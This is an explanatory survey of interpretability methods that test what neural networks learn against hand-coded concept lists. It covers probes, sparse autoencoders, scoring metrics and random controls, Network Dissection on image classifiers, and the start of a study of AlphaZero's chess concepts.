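# Testing what neural networks learn against hand-coded lists of human concepts

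## Hand-coded features, learned features and the reasons for comparing them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Programmers write a training procedure that changes these numbers until the program does its task well, such as recognising a picture, choosing a chess move or continuing a sentence. Nobody specifies which properties of the picture or the board the program should compute along the way. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those properties are. One common method is to compare the quantities inside a trained network with concepts that people have already named, such as pins and passed pawns in chess, "wheel" or "striped" in pictures, and binding sites in proteins.

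A learned feature is a quantity inside a trained network that nobody specified in advance. A hand-coded feature is a named concept that people fixed before the test. All the hand-coded features in one comparison make up a taxonomy, or concept list, which may be flat or a tree of categories. Researchers often use "feature" more loosely, for both the number inside the network and the idea in their heads. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a numerical value, a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input has or lacks, and an interpretable feature as one whose values follow the presence or absence of a single concept.

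### Activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its trained settings and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are called activations, and the whole list at one layer is an activation vector, which can be long. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each layer they examined outputs 16,384 numbers for a single position.

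The simplest candidate for a learned feature is one of those numbers, the activation of a single unit. Early work looked at units one at a time, but single units often respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, provided that each feature is active only rarely. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, which in practice means a weighted sum of the activations with fixed weights. If a layer had only three activations, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) would stand for 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some models do not represent every concept this way, but the methods below assume only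 that networks represent many concepts as directions.

### Concepts as programs and concepts as labels

Some concepts are easy to write as programs. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A detector for a pinned bishop is only a little longer. It removes each bishop in turn and returns 1 if an enemy piece then attacks a king that it did not attack before.

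A program can label a million chess positions overnight by exactly the same rule, but nobody can write a comparable rule for "cat", so people mark the cats by hand. Such annotation is slow, covers only the pictures that someone paid to have labelled, and contains the annotators' mistakes. Network Dissection, an early method for image networks, depends on hand-made labels from a picture collection named Broden. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes the method as measuring how far the region of a picture where a unit is active overlaps with the region that annotators outlined pixel by pixel. The paper identifies reliance on manual annotation as the method's main limit.

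Defining a concept with a program does not make it more objective. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions by hand-written rules. Its "threats" score adds up the threats on the board, but it also reflects a judgement about how much each one matters. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would weight threats differently, and McGrath and colleagues call their choice of ground truth arbitrary.

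### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a named concept from a network's activations. For the bishop pair, a researcher runs many positions through the network, records the activation vector *z* for each, and labels each position with the program. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w·z* + *b*) is near 1 when the pair is present and near 0 when it is absent. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the predictions are also accurate on positions not used in the fitting, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the concept.

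The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could itself compute the bishop pair from the locations of the pieces. As McGrath and colleagues discuss, no layer can add information to the input, so everything a probe reads at layer ten was already on the board. On this view, layers rearrange information to make it easier to extract, much as unscrambling a photograph makes it easier to read without adding information. The accuracy of a simple probe measures how far the layers have done this.

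A probe can look only for concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

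$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here *x* is the activation vector. The encoder multiplies *x* by the matrix *W_E*, adds the constants *b_E* and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result, *h*, has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. Each entry is called a latent and is a candidate learned feature. The decoder matrix *W_D* stores a direction for each latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its number in *h*, then adds the results and the constants *b_D* to produce *x̂*, an approximate copy of *x*.

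Training lowers the loss *L*, which is the squared error of the copy plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate. The directions in *W_D* have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking *h* and stretching *W_D* to match. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations.

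A dictionary has many more latents than the vectors it rewrites have numbers. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, used 4,096 or 8,192 latents for vectors of 512 numbers. The latents have no names, so someone, or nowadays usually a language model, has to look at the inputs on which each latent is most active and guess what they have in common.

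### Why researchers want a list

Researchers test learned features against hand-coded concepts, such as pins and passed pawns in chess, because a network's true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) treats this as the subject's starting difficulty, since the field has to study language models using substitutes whose own quality is uncertain.

The quantities in the training loss are poor substitutes. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size with exactly one active latent per input. It could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with the greatest possible sparsity, but it would only be an index of the data. Sparsity can also distort ordinary dictionaries. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both for a pig. It needs one fewer active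 latent if the "mammal" latent comes to mean "mammal except pig". Feature absorption is this failure of a general latent to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs that reconstruct their input well also find the features that make it up. They built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real networks are unlikely to store features as random directions, so these percentages do not carry over to them. The experiment does show that a good reconstruction score is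 not proof that an SAE has found the features.

The remaining option is to inspect the latents by hand. In their board-game work, Karvonen and colleagues object that such judgements depend on the researcher's knowledge of the domain and tend to be inconsistent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, add that researchers want to see human-like concepts in networks and so are prone to find them. Fixing a list of concepts in advance leaves researchers less room for interpretation, and two people who run the same test on the same latents get the same number.

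### Three roles for a list

In many studies, researchers use the list as an answer key. They assume a good extraction method should recover the named concepts, and they score a sparse autoencoder by how many it recovers.

Researchers can also use the labels behind the list to train a probe or fit a whole set of feature directions (a supervised dictionary), then test whether an SAE does as well without the labels. Peng and colleagues review one such comparison, on 113 text classification tasks, in which classifiers using an SAE's latents did not beat classifiers using the model's activations directly. They explain that an SAE's reconstruction of the activations contains less information than the originals. They conclude that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that the researcher could not have named beforehand, though they allow that SAE methods for known concepts could improve.

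The list may also be only a vocabulary for describing the network, as when a researcher reports that latent 2,317 is active when a bishop is pinned. A researcher using the list this way wants to know how much of the network it can describe, and does not grade the network against it.

The same result can be judged differently depending on how the hand-coded concepts are used. Suppose a latent fires for pinned bishops, but only on the king's side of the board. It scores poorly if the concepts serve as an answer key, and it performs worse than a probe trained on all pins. But if the concepts are used to describe what the network learned, it may be the most interesting latent in the dictionary.

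### Scoring a match

To compare a latent with a yes-or-no concept, researchers choose a threshold above which the latent counts as firing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) set it at zero in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Others set it at some fraction of the latent's largest activation.

Take 1,000 chess positions, of which 100 contain a pinned bishop, and a latent that fires on 50 of them, 45 times correctly. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 45/50 = 0.90. Recall is the share of true cases that the latent catches, 45/100 = 0.45. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

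$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.45}{0.90 + 0.45} = 0.60$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a detector with poor recall scores low even if its precision is excellent. Plain accuracy would greatly overstate how well this latent performs. It classifies 940 of the 1,000 positions correctly, but a latent that never fires would classify 900 correctly.

F1 also has a weakness, because a useless latent scores higher when the concept is more common. For the pinned bishop, a latent that fires on every position has precision 0.10, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.18. For a concept present in half the positions, the same latent would score 0.67. An average F1 over a list that mixes rare and common concepts is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

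### From the list to the network, and back

Researchers can take each concept on the list and find the latent that fits it best. Coverage, the score that Karvonen and colleagues introduced for board games, is the average F1 value of these best-fitting latents over all the concepts. Researchers can also take each latent and look for the concept that fits it best. Chanin describes a score of this kind for artificial data, where the true features serve as the list.

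Most of the concepts on a list can have a match in a network even if the list covers only a small fraction of the network's latents. Suppose a list has 100 concepts, a dictionary has 4,000 latents, and 90 of the concepts each closely match a different latent. Then 90% of the list has a match in the network, but 3,910 latents, about 98% of the dictionary, have no match on the list. Some of those latents may be noise, and others may represent concepts that the list omits.

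A medical imaging study suggests that such unmatched features deserve a second look. *Glyph* (2026) extracted features from Merlin, a network for medical images, and tried to interpret them using the matching radiology reports. This worked for 52.5% of the image features. Radiologists identified a meaning for many of the others when they looked at the images themselves. The vocabulary had come from the reports, which cover only what radiologists routinely write down.

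### What a match can mean

A high score shows that a learned feature correlates with a named concept on the test data. The feature may still represent something else that usually accompanies the concept, and McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe cannot tell the two apart. Testing on new positions does not help, because the concept and whatever accompanies it occur together there as well.

The natural remedy is to change the concept and hold everything else constant. Klotz and colleagues do this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and check that the matched latents switch on or off with that attribute. This is harder in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that the opponent can capture but that also shields its own king. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check and change several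 other concepts too.

In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activation followed the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, because they think it is a machine concept that only overlaps with the human one. They assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, so a reader who doubts this will be less worried by the name. The unit's score for matching sentiment can't settle the question, because it measures how much the two concepts overlap but doesn't describe the cases where they differ.

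Even when a learned feature truly matches a hand-coded one, the network may not use it, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. Testing whether the network uses the feature requires intervening on the activations themselves.

### What a mismatch can mean

A low score can mean that the network lacks the concept, but this is often the hardest explanation to establish because the extraction method may have missed the concept. Sharkey and colleagues mention dictionaries that are too small and training data that is too narrow as reasons for such misses. For example, SAEs trained on general text mostly had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text formatted as chat did have one.

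If a probe accurately predicts the pinned bishop from the same activations but no SAE latent matches it, the information is present and the SAE has lost it or spread it across several latents. If the probe also fails, the network may lack the concept, or may store it in a form that a weighted sum of activations can't recover.

The network may also divide the domain differently from the people who wrote the list. In feature splitting, several latents share one human concept. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, an SAE represents a "striped belly" with one latent for stripes and another for the belly region, and neither fits the label well by itself. Chanin makes a similar point about letters. People regard "letter L" as one concept, but the model may represent capital L and lowercase l separately, with nothing that joins them. For a concept that involves judgement, such as Stockfish's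 threats, a low score could mean that the network does not compute threats, or that it computes them and weighs them differently.

The hand-coded list is sometimes wrong. Sharkey and colleagues report a latent that tracked the grammaticality of English sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels. Scoring the latent against those labels would have counted some of its correct classifications as errors.

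There is no general procedure for telling these explanations apart. According to *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), when nobody can interpret a feature, the fault may lie in the model, the extracted features or the interpretation, and the field lacks ways to determine which.

### Random controls

Some agreement between features and concepts arises without any learning. A random control measures how much by running the same comparison on an untrained network, an untrained dictionary or a random target.

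Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a high score. An untrained network preserves much of its input, so a high score on one means that the concept was already easy to read from the input. McGrath and colleagues checked this more directly by training probes on the raw board. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, because a probe with 16,384 activations as input might fit anything. An untrained dictionary shows how well latents fit a concept by chance. The best of 8,000 latents will fit a given concept better than the best of 800, even if all of them are random, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE from that of the trained one.

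These controls can score nearly as well as fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of real language models while holding parts of each SAE at, or close to, their random starting values. On a test of how well a few latents predict named concepts, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. When a language model judged how interpretable the latents were, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90. The rest of each partly random SAE did learn, so the comparison does not prove that ordinary SAEs find nothing. But it shows that a score of 0.72 alone would have been very little evidence that the latents' directions were meaningful.

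### The worry about bias

Controls of this kind don't correct for the choice of concepts. A test against a list can find only the concepts on it, and an average over the list depends on which concepts the people who wrote it included and how finely they divided them. In their board-game study, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions and may miss relevant strategic concepts. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same problem for images, where the cues that matter may be local, entangled or specific to one dataset, and nobody knows all of them beforehand.

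Hewitt and colleagues describe this worry using two overlapping sets, the concepts humans have and the concepts machines have. Testing a machine against a human list can show which of the listed concepts it shares and which it lacks. The test cannot find concepts that only the machine has, and in a system that plays chess better than any person, those may be the ones most worth finding. How many of the machine's concepts the list misses, and how much this distorts the scores, will depend on the domain and on who wrote the list.

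## Units of image classifiers tested against labelled pictures

Later tests of learned features against concept lists largely follow the procedure that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced for image classifiers. Before then, researchers mostly named a unit by looking at the pictures that activated it most and writing down what those pictures had in common, which is slow for a layer with hundreds of units. Bau and colleagues replaced this judgement with a list of labelled concepts and a score. The networks they tested date from 2012 to 2016, before researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from trained networks, so the learned features here are single units.

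### The Broden list

The concepts come from the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. In slides for the conference talk, which has the same title as the paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give its size as 63,305 pictures and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six levels:

| Level | Classes | Average pictures per class | Source |
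|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Assigned by a program |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |

The classes in the table add up to 1,376, and the paper does not explain the difference from 1,197. For most concepts, annotators outlined the exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture.

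A pixel in Broden can have several labels. One that was "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is now labelled "cat", "leg" and a colour. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car. These choices limit what the test can find, so a unit that responds only to left legs can't get a label more specific than "leg".

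### From an activation map to a label

The networks are convolutional, so each unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Its output is a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map. A high number in the top left corner of the map means the unit responded to something in the top left of the picture.

To label a unit *k*, the procedure first collects its activations at every position in every picture and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled picture and keeps the region above the threshold. This region is the unit's mask, *M_k*. Finally, it compares the mask with the region *L_c* that carries the label for each concept *c*, using intersection over union (IoU):

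$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both sums leave out any picture *x* that has no labels at the same level as *c*, so pictures where nobody labelled textures don't lower a texture detector's score. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's overall score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that label at least one unit, so ten units labelled "dog" add only one to the score.

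Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels. A unit's mask then covers 50,000 pixels. If lamps cover 80,000 pixels and 15,000 of these are in the mask, the IoU is 15,000 / (50,000 + 80,000 − 15,000) = 0.13. This is fairly typical of the examples in the talk, where one unit scores 0.13 for "car" and another 0.15 for "road".

The unit would reach 0.04 with an overlap of just 5,000 pixels. Its precision would then be 0.10 and its recall 0.06, so nine-tenths of the area it picks out would contain no lamp. IoU converts directly to the F1 score:

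$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{0.08}{1.04} \approx 0.08$$

This threshold is very low, though still well above chance. A random mask of the same size would overlap the lamps by about 400 pixels, less than a tenth of the 5,000 needed. But the label is the best match among 1,197 concepts, so a chance match is more likely than in a test of one concept chosen beforehand.

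The fixed mask size also makes common concepts harder to match. If a concept covers an eighth of the pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% of them and lies entirely inside the concept has an IoU of only 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04. A unit that responded perfectly to a common colour could therefore fail to get a label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried other cut-offs. With larger masks, more units matched colours and textures, and two units that had matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched "brown". The label therefore describes what a unit responds to most strongly, and the unit's weaker responses may follow something more general.

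### Layers, networks and training tasks

Units in deeper layers matched more complex concepts. In AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, human raters could describe 57 of the 96 units in the first layer, mostly as responding to colours (36 units) or textures (19). In the fifth layer they could describe 194 of 256 units, of which 114 responded to objects and 12 to colours. Zhou and colleagues found the same trend in the automatic labels.

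*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later counted concepts in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. The paper used a longer list of 1,825 concepts and masks of 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched 28 objects and 25 parts.

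Deeper networks had more unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives counts for objects alone. Among networks trained to classify scenes from the Places collection, AlexNet had 81 object detectors covering 40 different objects, and ResNet had 774 covering 84. But ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet had one distinct object for about every 24 units and AlexNet one for about every 6. The extended paper acknowledges that the count may favour large networks, and VGG came first by the share of unique detectors.

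Size alone does not explain the differences. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the number of unique detectors rose, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not increase that number significantly.

The training task also mattered. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, where each picture has one main object. ResNet had 84 unique object detectors when trained on Places and 75 when trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that training a network to recognise scenes rewards it for detecting the several objects in each one. The most common object detectors in the ImageNet networks were for dogs, which appear in many ImageNet pictures.

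Bau and colleagues also tested networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. These results fit the idea that units come to represent whatever the task requires, but they depend on a list that names far more objects than textures.

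### Rotating the units

A layer of 256 units could match some concepts just because the list is long and the threshold for a match is low. Bau and colleagues tested a related possibility, that nearly any direction in the activation space would match a concept as well as a single unit does. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all 256. A rotation loses no information, so if the next layer first reverses it, the network gives exactly the same outputs.

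The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on top of a rotated layer. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation, so the rotation barely affected accuracy even though the layer matched far fewer concepts on the list.

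The experiment is a random control. About a fifth of the unique detectors would have appeared with randomly chosen directions in the same trained layer, and the rest depend on the particular units that training produced. The experiment does not show that units are the best features to study, because a concept could have a direction that spans many units, and a random rotation would be very unlikely to find it.

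Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, found that the result depends on the network's design. Rotation again reduced the number of units that matched a concept in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a version trained without the ReLU step at the tested output. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it treats individual units differently from mixtures of them. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step, rotation increased the number of matches. Both networks without the step had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50 before rotation. So naming single units is easier to justify in some layers than in others.

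### Concepts missing from Broden

Bau and colleagues warned that a unit scores badly if it matches a human concept that Broden lacks. The extended paper gives "the corner of a room" as an example. A unit may also be too specific for the list. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools covers a small part of the region labelled "chair" and may score below 0.04. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly, because it scores one unit at a time.

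In one check, human raters saw the image patches that most activated an AlexNet unit and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units that people had already managed to describe. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of Network Dissection's labels. In the first layer, they accepted 82% and 37%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to Broden, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of first-layer units well. Many of those units would have seemed to have no clear meaning if judged by the score alone.

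### Whether a labelled unit does the job its label suggests

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing the unit alters the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions. Freiesleben argues that Network Dissection provides weak evidence of the first condition and none of the second. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any unit, the best examples in the Network Dissection paper reached an IoU of about 0.30, and that paper does not justify its threshold of 0.04. Many concepts also matched several units, up to 37 for "airplane" in ResNet.

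A network that learned to tell kitchens from beaches can do so without most of the 1,197 concepts, so matching a quarter of them is a failure only if the network was expected to learn the whole list. Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units passed the threshold, but the workshop paper's counts imply that 38% passed for objects alone.

A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector, because IoU measures how well the unit outlines the object, and the unit has only a coarse grid to do that with. In the 2020 study, one VGG-16 unit had an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes. Bau and colleagues used that unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet's airplane pictures from the rest, with 85.6% accuracy on a balanced test where guessing would give 50%. No scene in the network's training data had the label "airplane".

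The second condition requires an intervention. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off units one at a time and measured accuracy on each of 365 scene classes. Without a unit that responds to beds, AlexNet's overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Without a waterfall unit, accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will look large partly by chance, but the classes with the largest drops matched what the units seemed to detect.

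Freiesleben found this unconvincing, since the average loss was only about 8%, and predicted that removing all 37 airplane units would reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for each class left an average accuracy of 53.0%.

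These experiments show that recognising each class depends mostly on a few units. They are weaker evidence about the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and looked at the labels afterwards. In a second experiment in the same study, they chose units by label. They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new pictures resembling its training data, in this case photographs of churches. When they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" in one layer, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

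This comes close to what Freiesleben asked for, although nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute. The test also used a network that makes pictures. An equivalent test for a classifier would remove every unit labelled "airplane" and check whether the network stops using airplanes as evidence.

### Different pictures, different explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the labelled pictures. They explained the same scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places, once with the 19,733 pictures in Broden that come from ADE and once with the 10,103 that come from Pascal.

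Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units using each of two datasets, ADE and Pascal, and 60 of the units received very different labels. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE (IoU 0.069) and a "horse" detector using Pascal (0.171). Another was labelled "tent" with one set and "bus" with the other. A unit can respond to two unrelated things, but the label from one set usually scored below 0.04 on the other. Other differences were harmless, such as "computer" becoming "tv".

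Explanations of whole classes also changed with the labelled dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to predict the classifier's output. For the same classifier, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE, but plaything and road when they used Pascal.

They also trained a probe for each of 32 concepts on each set and compared the directions. The probes were reasonably accurate, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Differences between the sets of pictures may explain this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE ones. Whatever the cause, an accurate probe does not establish that a network has one particular direction for a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues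 recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but few suitable collections exist.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' second concern was that some concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, bathtubs should be at least as easy to learn as bathrooms. They trained simple classifiers for Broden's concepts on the activations of an ImageNet network and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in one explanation of them ranged from 9.6% for screen door to 39.9% for toilet. On a collection of bird pictures, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

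The comparison favours the classes, because the whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a simple classifier applied to the network's existing activations. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the network has no representation of bathtubs, but it makes it doubtful that the network first identifies all five concepts and then infers the bathroom from them.

The third question was how many concepts people can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which concepts were present in a picture, then guess which of four classes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per picture. With 32 concepts, they found 56.8% and took 46 seconds. They guessed the model's prediction correctly about 64% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. People who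 saw only example pictures for each class guessed correctly 60% of the time, in under 12 seconds.

Ramaswamy and colleagues offered participants explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Of the participants, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. The researchers conclude that an explanation should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit applies only to explanations that people read, and a computer can still score units against a list of thousands of concepts.

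### Labels without a fixed list

In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to outline the concepts automatically, which let them test units on pictures that nobody had annotated. The list of concepts was still fixed, and the outlines contained more errors than human annotations. The segmentation network's average IoU for objects was only 23.4%.

Open-vocabulary labelling, which had become common by 2025 and 2026, also removes the need for a fixed list. One approach uses a model that measures how well any picture fits any phrase, so a researcher can try thousands of words without outlining anything in the pictures. Another gives a vision-language model the pictures that most activate a unit and has it write a description. Either approach could produce the label "corner of a room", which Broden could not provide.

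People can also label units without a list. Bau and colleagues (2017) used human descriptions from an earlier study, in which raters looked at each unit's top pictures and wrote short phrases. These phrases sometimes differed from Network Dissection's labels. The raters described one AlexNet unit as "horizontal lines" where the automatic label was "crosswalk", and another as "windows" where it was the texture "chequered". In each case, both descriptions may fit the top pictures equally well. Choosing between them requires testing the unit on new pictures that have one property but not the other.

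Labels from an open vocabulary still depend on the collection of pictures, so an error like the pool table labelled as a horse could happen here too. They also depend on the text the labelling model learned from, much as the radiology reports limited the labels in the *Glyph* study. A model that writes descriptions will usually produce a plausible phrase for any set of pictures, even a random one, so its labels need the same controls as labels from a list. Freiesleben reviews evidence that image classifiers rely partly on textures that predict the right answer but people do not use. Such textures may have no name, and a unit that responds to one will probably be named after the objects that have that texture.

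## AlphaZero tested against human chess concepts

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder test than the image classifiers in Network Dissection. Those classifiers learned from photographs that people had chosen and labelled, so it isn't surprising that some of their units matched a list of human concepts. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, never saw a human game, and came to play better than any person. McGrath and colleagues chose it because any human concepts found in its network can't have come from human training data.

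The rules of chess still account for some of the agreement. A player in check must get out of check, so a network that predicts good moves has to distinguish positions where a player is in check from those where neither is. Finding a representation of check is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero's concepts resemble human ones. A match with a concept that isn't in the rules, such as how safe a king is behind its pawns, would be better evidence.

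### The network and the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore lines of play, then picks a move. It usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its value towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the search stronger in the next games. McGrath and colleagues ran this loop for a million training steps, saved copies of the network (checkpoints) along the way, and studied only the network, without the search.

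AlphaZero's input describes the current position and the seven before it with 7,616 numbers. Each of the twenty layers that follow has 16,384 activations arranged in a grid, with 256 for each of the board's 64 squares. A layer copies the previous layer's activations and adds terms computed from neighbouring squares. Information about a piece therefore takes several layers to reach distant squares.

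### A list taken from a rival program

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8. This engine uses hand-written rules to score twelve aspects of a position, such as material, mobility and king safety, and combines the scores into a total. Most of the 93 concepts are versions of these twelve scores and the total, calculated for each side, for the difference between the sides, and for different phases of the game. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, most of them narrower.

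| Concept | Source | What the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Stockfish 8 | A score based on how many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Stockfish 8 | A score based on attackers near the king, its pawn shelter and several penalties |
| Space | Stockfish 8 | A score based on safe squares behind the centre, on the four middle files |
| Knight fork | Custom | Whether an unpinned knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once |
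| Mate threat | Custom | Whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn |
| Isolated pawns | Custom | The number of pawns with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file |
| Same-colour pawns | Custom | For a side with one bishop, the number of its pawns on squares of the bishop's colour |

The list has 209 entries but far fewer distinct ideas, because many entries are variants of each other. A few entries record whether the next move in the game was a capture on a particular square. That depends on what a human player decided to do, so these entries do not fit the researchers' definition of a concept as a function of the network's input.

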